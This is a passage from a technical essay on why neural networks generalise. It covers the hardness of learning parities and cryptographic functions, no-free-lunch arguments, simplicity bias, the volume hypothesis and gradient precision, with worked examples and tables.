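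The proof compares the real run with a run on coin tosses, where the network can do no better than chance. If functions in the class barely predict one another, the two runs' gradients are usually almost equal at each step, and the noise hides the difference. The remaining differences add up over the run, and their total limits how far the two runs can diverge statistically, and so how far the real accuracy can rise above 50%.

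For random parities on 100 bits, two independent draws coincide with probability 2^(−100), in which case the squared average is 1. Otherwise it is 0. CP is therefore 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31), and the last factor in the bound takes these values:

| Batch size m | (1/m + CP)^(1/4) | Largest JF/σ for which the bound keeps accuracy to 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10⁸ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Full gradient | 3 × 10^(−8) | about 340,000 |

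At batch size 1, the bound is useless in practice. On a single input, the product of two functions' values is 1 or −1. Its square is always 1, so every pair of functions looks perfectly correlated, however unrelated they are over all inputs. The bound becomes ½ − JF/σ, which is negative unless the noise swamps the gradients of the entire run. No proof could close this gap for all starting weights, because the specially built network in the previous section learns parity from one example per step, even with a little noise. At a more usual batch size of 1,000, the factor is still 0.18, so the bound remains weak.

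Even for the full gradient, the general formula can fail to give a useful limit in realistic settings. With a million weights, a learning rate of 0.01, 10,000 steps, gradient entries capped at 1 and noise of 0.001, Abbe and Sandon's ceiling on the junk flow is 100,000. JF/σ could therefore be as high as 10⁸, and multiplying by the fourth root of CP, 3 × 10^(−8), gives 3, which sets no limit. For parities, they prove a tighter version that uses the square root of CP instead. The product is then about 10^(−7), so the trained network is essentially guessing.

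In this result, full-batch gradient descent fails on parities once n is large enough, even if the noise has a variance of only 2^(−n/10) and training runs for nearly 2^(n/10) steps. Noise that small in the labels themselves would not harm a method such as Gaussian elimination.

The theorem concerns a random parity and any fixed initial weights, but practitioners usually have one target and random initial weights. Abbe and Sandon connect the two cases by symmetry. When the initial weights are independent and random, their distribution is the same for every input position, so all parities of 50 bits are equally hard to learn, and a network that fails on a typical one will fail on every one.

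### Parity without averages

None of this makes parity hard for every method. Suppose that a learner knows a target is a parity on some of three bits, now written as 0 and 1, and sees that 110 gives 1, 011 gives 1 and 111 gives 0. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ record which positions belong to the parity. Modulo 2, the examples become

c₁ + c₂ = 1, c₂ + c₃ = 1, c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives c₃ = 1. The second then gives c₂ = 0, and the first gives c₁ = 1, so the parity uses the first and third bits. Gaussian elimination can find a parity on 100 bits from little more than 100 examples, whereas the statistical query learner needed about 10^24 queries.

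Gaussian elimination can learn parity efficiently because it uses the exact label of each example, which averaging obscures. The lower bounds therefore limit only methods that learn from averages.

Ordinary elimination relies on exact labels. If a random quarter of the labels are wrong, about 530 examples still carry enough information to identify a parity on 100 bits. But elimination fails because it sums many examples, and the resulting equations have almost random right-hand sides, as the first section explained. The algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman keeps the sums short but needs far more data.

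One version divides the 100 positions into four blocks of 25. It sorts the examples by their values on the first block and adds together pairs with the same values there, which cancels that block. Repeating this for the second and third blocks leaves sums of eight examples that involve only the last 25 positions. The label of such a sum is right about 50.2% of the time. Several million sums are still enough to identify the right subset of the last block among the 34 million possibilities, and the algorithm can then solve the other blocks in turn.

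This takes around 110 million examples instead of 530, but a computer can process that many. On 1,000 bits, even the best division into blocks would need more than 10^40 steps. Smaller blocks require longer sums, which carry less signal, and larger blocks take more examples to cancel, so no block size makes the number of steps polynomial.

Gaussian elimination can learn parity, but not when some labels are randomly wrong. Statistical query algorithms handle that noise automatically but cannot learn parity. No one has proved that an efficient algorithm for noisy parity is impossible, but cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that none exists. If the assumption is correct, no efficient learner can learn noisy parity, including SGD from any starting point.

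### Functions that hide a key

Valiant's remark about ciphers showed that some functions with fast programs are unlearnable if secure ciphers exist. It left open whether such functions must be complicated. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, found such functions in some of the simplest classes that theorists study.

Their method is to show that a learner could break a public-key cipher. In the RSA cipher, the public key is a pair of numbers, N and e, where N is the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message x, the sender computes y = xᵉ modulo N. The recipient, who holds a secret exponent d, recovers x by computing yᵈ modulo N. With the toy values N = 55, e = 3 and d = 27, the message 2 becomes 8, and 8²⁷ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55.

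Now let the target function take an encrypted message and output whether the original was odd or even. Anyone can produce training data for this function without knowing the secret, by choosing random messages, encrypting them with the public key, and labeling each encrypted message by whether the original was odd or even. An algorithm that efficiently learned the function from such examples would therefore give an efficient attack on RSA. A small but noticeable edge over guessing would be enough, because cryptographers have shown that an attacker who can predict this one bit with such an edge can recover the whole message.

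The function looks simpler still if the input also lists the remainders of y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, which anyone can compute. Decryption then means multiplying a hidden subset of the listed numbers. Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, the toy key selects y¹⁶, y⁸, y² and y. For y = 8 these are 36, 16, 9 and 8, and their product again leaves a remainder of 2. As with parity, the learner has to find a hidden subset, but here the selected numbers are multiplied modulo N, and nobody knows a fast equivalent of Gaussian elimination for that.

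Shallow circuits can carry out this multiplication. Kearns and Valiant could therefore show that, if RSA is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn all Boolean formulas of polynomial size, or all networks of threshold units with a certain fixed number of layers. They proved the same for finite automata, machines that read the input one symbol at a time and have a limited number of internal states. These results hold whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes, so using a larger network or a different architecture would not help.

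This limit is much stronger than the one on statistical queries because it applies to SGD, evolutionary search and methods nobody has invented yet. It rests on unproven assumptions, though. A fast method of factoring large numbers would break RSA, and a large enough quantum computer could factor them quickly. The result also concerns learning a whole class under every distribution of inputs. A network with the secret exponent built into its weights would decrypt correctly, and many individual formulas are easy to learn.

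### Which functions the world supplies

The main reply to all these results is that nobody needs to learn random tables, and only cryptographers have much reason to construct functions that defeat learners. If the functions people care about are different, the limits may seldom matter in practice.

The reply to the no-free-lunch theorem largely succeeds. If all 2^128 functions are equally likely, then after seeing 64 labels, a learner still has only a 50% chance of guessing the 65th, whatever the first 64 were. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, it is no surprise that all learners perform equally well.

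Wolpert says he does not endorse the assumption. He uses the uniform average to compare algorithms, and argues that rejecting it does not by itself favour any particular one. Among non-uniform distributions over targets, as many favour algorithm B as favour algorithm A, so anyone who prefers A must give a reason to expect a distribution that favours it. On this view, the theorem also applies to Solomonoff induction, which starts from a distribution that favours short programs, and its users have to defend that choice.

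Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that counting distributions equally repeats the original assumption one level up, where it is no better justified, and they put the burden of proof on Wolpert. They seem right that equal counting has no special status, since nobody has explained what it would mean for the universe to draw target functions at random. But Wolpert is still right about the more modest point that preferring cross-validation to its opposite rests on an assumption about the world, even if, as he observes, no scientist disputes it.

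Replying to the parity argument requires evidence about natural tasks, and theorists offer mostly intuition. In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) say they believe that typical labels for images and sounds do not have low cross-predictability. For example, the objects in a photograph are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights will probably compute something slightly correlated with that pixel's colour, which gives gradient descent a starting point that it lacks for a parity on many bits. This is a plausible explanation of why images are easier, but it is not based on measurement.

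Although low cross-predictability proves that certain kinds of training fail, high cross-predictability does not show that they will succeed. Abbe and Sandon describe a class in which the target is sometimes a constant function and otherwise a random table. For 100-bit inputs, the target is constant about 43% of the time, which makes the cross-predictability about 0.19, far higher than the 10^(−30) of random parities. Yet whenever the target is a random table, no efficient method can learn it.

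Some hard functions also occur in real data because people put them there. Computers add parity bits to stored data to detect errors, and they encrypt most web traffic. A model trained to predict raw network data would encounter both. There is ordinarily no reason to have a model infer these functions from examples, since programs that compute them already exist. It is harder to say whether the tasks people care about contain parity-like parts, and none of these theorems helps to decide that.

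The remaining part of the no-free-lunch theorem needs no assumption about which functions are likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state it for algorithms whose only input is data. Any such algorithm does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. They add that many standard methods also take as input a model, a hypothesis class that the user chooses to suit the problem, and that theory can show such a method to be good relative to that choice. In deep learning, the architecture, starting weights and training procedure together largely fill the role of the model, whether or not anyone chose them to suit the problem. Real data sets, unlike random ones, usually compress well, so a single bias might suit many of them. If the same kind of network can learn to label photographs and to predict protein structures, its bias must suit both, but the impossibility theorems do not identify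 that bias.

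## The case that inductive bias decides what is learned

Theorists who emphasize inductive bias argue that a learner's success depends on whether the functions it favors, among those that fit the data, suit the problems people give it. If they do, a hypothesis class that contains every function does no harm.

A small change to the bound in the first section makes this precise. That bound treated all |H| functions alike, so the number of examples depended on ln|H|. Suppose instead that before seeing any data we give each function f a prior probability P(f), with the probabilities adding up to 1. In the proof, we then divide the allowed failure probability δ among the functions in proportion to P(f) instead of equally. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function f that fits all m examples and satisfies

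m ≥ (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

has an error rate of at most ε. The size of the class has dropped out. Take ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, and a learner that always outputs the most probable function that fits. If the target has a prior probability of 2^(−30), about 510 examples are enough, and if it has 2^(−1000), about 14,000 are. It makes no difference how many other functions the class contains.

However, the prior probabilities must add up to 1, so at most 2^30 functions, about a billion, can each have a prior probability of 2^(−30) or more. That is a tiny fraction of the 2^128 functions on seven bits. A learner can favour some functions only by disfavouring others, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires.

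### From weights to functions

A neural network has a prior of this kind, although nobody designs it. Before training, a network with random weights computes some function, and P(f) is the probability that this function is f. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others.

For a single unit with two inputs, we can calculate exactly how often random parameters produce each function. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ be +1 or −1, and let the unit output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + θ is positive and 0 otherwise. We draw w₁, w₂ and θ independently from the same bell curve, centred on zero. The two constant functions and the four functions that copy or negate one input each come up about 10.8% of the time, compared with 6.25% if all 16 Boolean functions of two bits were equally likely. The eight functions that single out one combination of inputs,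 such as AND and OR, each come up about 4.4% of the time. Parity and its negation never come up, because no single unit can compute them.

Larger networks can compute every function of a few bits, but the probabilities become far more uneven. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), describe the pattern with a bound:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. Each extra bit of description divides the upper bound on a function's probability by 2^a. No algorithm can compute K(f) for every function, so Mingard and colleagues estimate it. They write the function's outputs as one string of bits and apply a Lempel–Ziv measure. Like common file compressors, this measure relies on repetition, so a string that keeps repeating earlier patterns has low complexity.

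The formula resembles Solomonoff's weighting of programs of length L by 2^(−L). Informally, a function with a short description constrains only a few features of the weights, so random draws produce it more often. But the formula gives only an upper bound, so a function can have a short description and still be very improbable, as parity is for the single unit.

The decay matters because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with description length K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability near its ceiling, the probability that a random network computes some function of complexity K is proportional to

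2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K).

When a = 1, the two exponentials cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. When a = 0.5, a random network is about a trillion (2^40) times as likely to compute a function of complexity 100 as one of complexity 20. So even an enormous preference for simple functions can be too weak to outweigh the greater number of complex ones.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

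Networks favour simple functions, but they might generalise for some other reason, so Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the bias within one architecture. Their networks had seven-bit inputs, ten layers of 40 units, and the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. They drew the starting weights from a bell curve and varied its standard deviation, σ_w. When σ_w is low, similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers, but when it is high the network becomes chaotic, meaning that successive layers push similar inputs apart.

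Random sampling showed that at σ_w = 1, the probability is spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity, as in the case a = 1. At σ_w = 8, complex functions dominate. The simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but the average probability is 2^(−128), so any one of them would come up only about once in 30 trillion draws.

Mingard and colleagues then used a variant of SGD to train networks from both kinds of start on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, with 1,000 different starts for each target. They trained each network until it made no errors on those inputs, then tested it on the other 64. On simple targets, the σ_w = 1 networks made significantly fewer test errors. Their advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and both kinds did badly on very complex targets. The σ_w = 1 networks most often learned a function simpler than the target,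 while the σ_w = 8 networks most often learned a more complex one.

Another of their experiments bears on whether a large hypothesis class does harm. With 100 training examples, they set a maximum complexity and discarded any solution above it. For a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the data, the error rose steadily as they raised the maximum beyond the complexity of the target, much as the bound with ln|H| suggests. The error of the σ_w = 1 networks hardly changed. These networks could represent complex functions, but in 10,000 samples training never produced one with a complexity above about 70 on the Lempel–Ziv scale, while the σ_w = 8 networks never produced one below that level.

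The prior also roughly predicts what training will find. A function with error rate ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. A function that is wrong on 5% of inputs therefore has about a 3.8% chance of fitting 64 examples, and one that is wrong on half has almost no chance. For each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues took this probability for the most accurate functions and multiplied it by the probability that a random network computes a function of that complexity. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that SGD found, for both values of σ_w and several training set sizes.

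The evidence from images is less direct. Errors also increased with σ_w on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. But there are too many possible functions to repeat the same calculation. Changing σ_w affects the prior, but also where training starts and how easily it proceeds, so lower accuracy may not come from a weaker preference for simplicity. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all. They expect other biases, including those of the optimiser, to help explain why some networks generalise better than others.

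### Whether real problems have short descriptions

A preference for simple functions helps only if the functions people want are simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested this by using trained networks to compress labels. Imagine sending the labels of a data set to someone who already has the inputs. Without a model, each label from C classes takes log₂ C bits. Suppose that both sides have a model that gives the correct label yᵢ of input xᵢ a probability of p(yᵢ|xᵢ). A standard coding method then needs only about −log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ) bits for that label. The sender must also describe the model, so

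K(labels given inputs) ≤ −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ) + K(p) + small terms.

The labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take about 166,000 bits to encode without a model. Goldblum and colleagues compressed them to far fewer, even after counting the bits for the network and the decoding software, and did the same for most of the tabular data sets they tried. Random labels can almost never be compressed this way, because very few long strings have short descriptions, so a saving of even 100 bits all but rules them out. Goldblum and colleagues also proved a form of the no-free-lunch theorem based on description length. For nearly every set of random labels, any model with a description much shorter than the data predicts those labels hardly better than guessing.

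The same bias can suit very different problems. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, treated each column as a pixel, and trained image networks on the results. Although these "images" had no spatial meaning, the trained networks were so compressible that a bound based on description length guaranteed most of their accuracy. In other experiments, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave number sequences with short formulas exponentially higher probability than complex ones. Language models with random weights also gave simpler sequences higher probability.

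These results count against the assumption that all labelings are equally likely, but a function can have a short description and still be unlearnable by some methods, as parity shows. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels with trained networks, so they could detect only structure that networks can find. Their data sets may also be unrepresentative, because people rarely publish benchmarks on which every method fails.

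### Simple in which language?

Description length depends on the language used. For any two universal programming languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant hardly matters for large data sets, but a Boolean function on seven bits can be described by listing its 128 outputs, and a translator could easily be longer than that list. In principle, changing the language could therefore reverse which of any two such functions has the shorter description.

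Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, including, for images, an estimate of how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. This makes it less likely that their findings are an accident of the Lempel–Ziv measure, but some reasonable measures disagree about which functions are complex. Parity has a very short program, yet it is the most complex function by average sensitivity, a measure that helps to describe the bias of transformers.

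One solution is to let the learner define the language. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) measures a rule's description length by how quickly a network learns it. The network is trained on more and more examples, and the description length is the total number of extra bits it needs to encode each new batch of labels, compared with the fully trained network. A rule that the network learns from a few examples therefore has a short description length. This definition risks making the theory circular, because "networks prefer simple rules" may then mean only that networks learn first whatever they learn fast. The claim still makes a real prediction if measurements on one data set can be used to forecast what a network will learn from another, which Marty and colleagues tested.

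### Shortcuts

Their test concerned shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that predicts the labels in its training data but not elsewhere. In a standard example, a network meant to distinguish water birds from land birds classifies them by the background. Water is easier to recognise than the details of a bird's body, so a simplicity bias favours the wrong rule.

Marty and colleagues model a learner as choosing the rule that minimizes L + N × D. L is the rule's description length, and N is the number of training examples. D is the average number of extra bits the rule needs per label, compared with the best possible predictor.

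Suppose, with invented figures, that the background rule has L = 100 and D = 0.5, while a rule based on the bird's body has L = 2,000 and D = 0.1. The background rule has the lower total, L plus D times the number of examples, up to 1,900/0.4 = 4,750 examples. After that, the body rule does. A third rule, which also uses subtle traces of where each photograph was taken, has L = 20,000 and D = 0. Its total is the lowest after 18,000/0.1 = 180,000 examples, but it may fail on photographs from a new place. In this model, more data leads the learner to drop one unreliable cue and later to adopt another.

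To test the model, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than five. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable cue. A watermark in the last column of pixels predicted the training labels well, but using it required memorising many patterns. They estimated L and D for each cue, calculated where networks should switch rules, and compared this with where trained networks did switch. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Networks stopped using colour sooner when it was noisier, and started using the watermarks later when there were more patterns to memorise.

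The real networks switched gradually between the cues and used both for a while, whereas the model picks a single rule. The cues were also artificial and easy to separate. Cues in ordinary photographs and text are seldom so easy to separate, so the method may predict much less well there.

If the background matches the label in every training photograph, the background rule has D = 0, and the learner never switches to the body rule, however large N is. More data moves a learner away from a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on some of the new examples. The bias can also cause problems when there is no shortcut. Mingard and colleagues note that if it were too strong, complex functions would become hard to find even when they were correct.

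### Guess and check

Even if a simplicity bias explains why networks generalise, it isn't obvious where the bias comes from. Most settings of a network's weights may produce simple functions, so that almost any method of fitting the data would generalise. Or gradient descent may tend to find solutions that generalise, even though they are rare among those that fit the data.

A procedure called guess and check removes gradient descent's influence on which weights are found. It draws all the weights at random, tests the network on the training data, and repeats this until a network fits. The result is a random sample from the weight settings that fit. The volume of a set of settings is the probability of drawing one of them. The volume hypothesis holds that settings that generalise well make up most of the volume of those that fit. If this is true, guess and check should generalise about as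 well as gradient descent.

The expected number of guesses is one divided by the probability that a random network fits the data. For 32 labels with two classes, a network with no useful bias would need about 2^32 guesses, or four billion. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, explain that the expected number of guesses plays the role of |H| in the first section's bound. A network with a suitable bias needs fewer guesses and, by the same logic, fewer examples.

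The first experiments gave conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues (2022) proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025), they found that guess and check matched gradient descent and improved with wider networks. Peleg and Hein (2024) found that guess and check did worse than gradient descent, most clearly in wide networks. Extra width helped gradient descent but not guess and check, and extra depth hurt both. They argued that the earlier result came from how Chiang and colleagues initialised the weights and normalised the loss. But Peleg and Hein could test only two-class problems with at most 32 training examples, because more would have taken too many guesses.

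### Width and depth

Alexander and colleagues proved that either answer can be right in a problem much simpler than image recognition. The learner has to reconstruct a hidden matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries with known weights. The matrix has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. A 5-by-5 matrix of rank one has 25 entries, but nine numbers determine it, so 15 measurements can be enough for a learner that favours low rank. The network represents its answer as a product of matrices, one for each layer, sometimes with an activation function between them.

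As the layers get wider, guess and check gets worse until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the measurements. The entries of the product in a very wide random network behave like independent draws from a bell curve, so fitting the measured combinations gives no information about the unmeasured ones, just as known labels give no information about the rest in the no-free-lunch theorem. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small starting weights does recover the matrix, at least with two layers and no activation function, so the volume hypothesis is provably false in that case.

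Increasing the depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound until the product is close to rank one. If the hidden matrix also has rank one, the probability that guess and check generalises badly falls at least as fast as one over the number of layers.

Both theorems rest on narrow assumptions. The depth result requires a rank-one target, no activation function and rescaled weights, so it assumes a problem that suits the bias of deep products. The width result covers only antisymmetric activation functions, such as tanh. It also fixes the permitted training error in advance, and a stricter limit for wider networks might restore good generalisation.

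The width theorem also depends on inputs that have nothing in common. In its proof, each column of the matrix corresponds to a network's output on an input that is 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere. Two photographs usually have something in common, and a wide random network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. This is probably why very wide networks need not lose their bias on other problems. On seven-bit Boolean functions, Mingard and colleagues found that calculations for infinitely wide networks closely matched the results of training much smaller ones.

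### Counting the solutions

Yang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular simulation, rather than random guessing, to estimate how much of the weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. Pakman and colleagues report that in many of these models, the most common test performance among weight settings with low training loss matched or exceeded that of carefully tuned SGD. In one example, the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough.

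Pakman and colleagues noticed that the favourable results came from large training sets and the unfavourable results from very small ones, so they studied training sets of intermediate size. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, nearly all in the fully connected layers. They allowed each weight to be only +1 or −1, which made the number of possible settings finite. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, to estimate how many settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy.

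The algorithm repeatedly flips a few weights, then accepts or rejects the change. It keeps a running estimate of how common each combination of accuracies is, and raises that estimate each time it visits the combination. It is less likely to accept moves towards combinations it estimates to be common. When it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to the true proportions. The longest run took 645 hours.

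The table gives percentage test accuracies on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Each cell lists the accuracy for random sampling from the networks that fit all the training data, then for full-batch gradient descent, then for SGD. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, basic | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
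| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, basic | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

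Random sampling does far better than blind guessing, so the architecture provides a useful bias on its own. Full-batch gradient descent beats random sampling by 21 to 30 points with 30 examples and by 5 to 14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias matters more as the data grow. They say this reconciles the findings of Peleg and Hein with those of Yang and colleagues.

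The trend is less clear than that conclusion suggests. Most of the narrowing happens between 30 and 300 examples. From 300 to 600, SGD's lead grows slightly in three of the six rows, though these increases are smaller than the variation between runs. Gaps in accuracy also tend to shrink as every method improves, so errors are worth comparing too. On MNIST with 30 examples, random sampling makes 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 it makes 1.9 to 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the ratio falls. Six hundred images are also very few by modern training standards.

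The noise in SGD does not explain the optimiser's advantage, because full-batch gradient descent beat SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Following gradients seems to favour better solutions than a typical fit, even without that noise.

Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a basic explanation. Whether a weight setting generalises well depends on the true labels of new inputs, so no region of weight space is good in itself. In their view, good solutions fill a large volume because the architecture favours simple functions and the targets are simple.

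### Whether training keeps the initial bias

A bias present in random networks may survive training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different sizes. With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, the networks fitted over 99.5% of the training data whatever the size of their starting weights. Yet test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 barely changed this gap.

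Other training methods largely removed the dependence. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, reduced the spread to 4.3 points. Well-tuned SGD with a higher learning rate, weight decay and several other standard techniques reduced it to zero and reached 94.2% accuracy, the highest in the study.

A network that computes a × b × x, where a and b are its weights, shows how training can preserve a trace of the starting weights. With very small steps of gradient descent, the change in a is some number times b, and the change in b is the same number times a, so a² − b² stays constant. Weight decay shrinks this difference exponentially, and larger steps also change it. Das and colleagues argue that something similar happens in large networks, so the total amount of regularisation, explicit or built into the optimiser, determines how fast the effect of the starting weights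 fades.

They conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from the training recipe, not from the prior of random networks. Their experiment does not establish this, because they changed the size of the starting weights but not the architecture. Any preference the architecture has at every weight size would remain even when the spread was zero.

Their networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer. Scaling up a normalised layer's weights therefore hardly changes the function, but it makes a step of the same length smaller relative to the weights. The spread under plain SGD may partly come from these smaller steps rather than from a bias inherited from the starting functions.

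### What would settle it for large networks

Guess and check cannot settle the question for large networks. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate that random weights have about a one in 10^(360 million) chance of almost exactly reproducing the behaviour of Pythia 31M, which is tiny for a language model.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate these volumes by starting from the trained weights, moving in random directions, and measuring how far they can go before the network's behaviour changes noticeably. In an image network with 3.4 million weights, they compared a normal version with one trained to fit its data but do badly on other images. The second version occupied a smaller volume. This agrees with the volume hypothesis, but it doesn't show that ordinary training finds the normal version because of its volume. They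 also say that nobody knows how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

A direct test would compare volume with how often training produces each result. Two rules might fit the training data equally well, such as going by the bird and going by the background. If random weights that fit the data follow the first rule a thousand times as often as the second, and training from random starts also produces it about a thousand times as often, volume explains the choice. If the ratio from training is very different, or changes greatly between optimisers that reach the same training loss, the optimiser matters in its own right. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating how often training produces a given behaviour by measuring the region of starting weights that leads to it, but they leave this to future work.

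Researchers could do part of the test without estimating any volumes. They could train many copies of one architecture to the same loss with different optimisers, and compare what the copies do on inputs where the two rules disagree. Repeating this with several architectures would show how much of the variation comes from the architecture and how much from the optimiser. The experiments would have to cover several widths, depths and amounts of data, because the smaller studies suggest that the answer depends on all three.

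## What gradient descent does with hard functions in practice

The universality theorem relies on specially built starting weights, and the hardness results apply to learners that receive only imprecise averages. Ordinary training, with random starting weights and batches of a few dozen to a few thousand examples, fits neither description. It fails on parities of many bits and learns parities of a few bits slowly. It can learn functions of much higher degree if they also contain simpler terms to build on.

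### Batch size and precision

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, reconcile the theorems using the batch size b and the precision ρ of the gradient. In their model, every entry of the gradient lies between −1 and 1, and the computer rounds it to a multiple of ρ. For n-bit inputs and networks of polynomial size, they prove two results:

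- If ρ < 1/(8b), SGD on a suitable network can match any efficient method of learning from examples.
- If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD on any network can do no more than a statistical query learner.

Full-batch gradient descent on a fixed set of m examples can also match any efficient method that uses m examples, provided that gradients are computed to precision ρ < 1/(8m). The information that Gaussian elimination needs can therefore survive averaging, but it is lost when rounding error or noise is large compared with one example's contribution to the average.

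To see where the first threshold comes from, suppose a learner queries the fraction of examples in a batch of size b that have a 1 in the first position. The true fraction is a multiple of 1/b, so if the error is below 1/(2b), rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact count. The learner then picks 0 or 1 for the first bit, with probability proportional to its count. On a fresh batch, it queries the second bit among the examples that begin with the bit it picked. It continues this way until only one example in the batch matches, and the averages then give that example's remaining bits. The learner has one complete example with an exact label, and it can repeat the process until it has enough examples to run Gaussian elimination.

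The second threshold comes from sampling error. An average over b examples typically differs from the average over all possible inputs by about 1/√b. If ρ is much larger than that, rounding hides the difference, and the gradient gives no more information than a statistical query would.

For a batch of 1,000, the first condition requires ρ to be below 1/8,000, which takes 13 bits of precision. With 8 bits, the condition holds for batches of up to 31 examples. At that precision, the statistical query limit applies only to batches well above 65,536, because b must exceed 1/ρ² by a logarithmic factor. Many ordinary batch sizes fall between these figures, where neither theorem applies.

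These thresholds describe what training could achieve on the best possible network. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues also use specially built networks, so their results don't show what a randomly initialised network learns.

### Gradients that hardly depend on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d units to predict the parity of a random subset of d input bits. The network was large enough to represent every parity on d bits, but its accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew. At around d = 30, it did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

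Their explanation is that the gradient is almost the same whichever parity generated the labels. The part of the gradient that depends on the target is the average, over all inputs, of the label times the derivative of the network's output. Let G² be the average squared length of that derivative. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the sum of this part's squared lengths over all 2^d parities is at most G², by the same Pythagorean argument as in the statistical query bound. Its expected squared length for a randomly chosen parity is therefore at most G²/2^d.

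At d = 30, the target typically shifts the gradient by no more than G/32,768. Detecting a shift that small among the random differences between examples takes about a billion examples. At d = 100, the shift is at most about 10^(−15) times G, which is close to the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic.

The bound holds for every architecture and at any weights fixed in advance, so a deeper or wider network would not help. It concerns only the average gradient over all inputs, so it doesn't contradict the universality theorem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues report a similar bound for functions of real-valued inputs, such as the cosine of a weighted sum with unknown weights, so binary inputs alone don't explain why parity is hard.

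### Parities of a few bits

A random subset of 30 bits usually has about 15 members, but gradient descent can learn parities of only a few bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network on parities of k hidden bits out of n, with n equal to 10, 20 or 30 and k equal to 2, 3 or 4. The networks saw new examples at every step, in batches of 1 to 1,024. For every combination, at least one learning rate gave perfect accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. Small transformers also learned these parities, but needed batches of at least 16.

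On these small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to an exponent proportional to k. This is close to the best a statistical query learner could do, since it needs on the order of n^k queries. But the exponent got worse for larger n, so the experiments do not show that training continues to scale this well.

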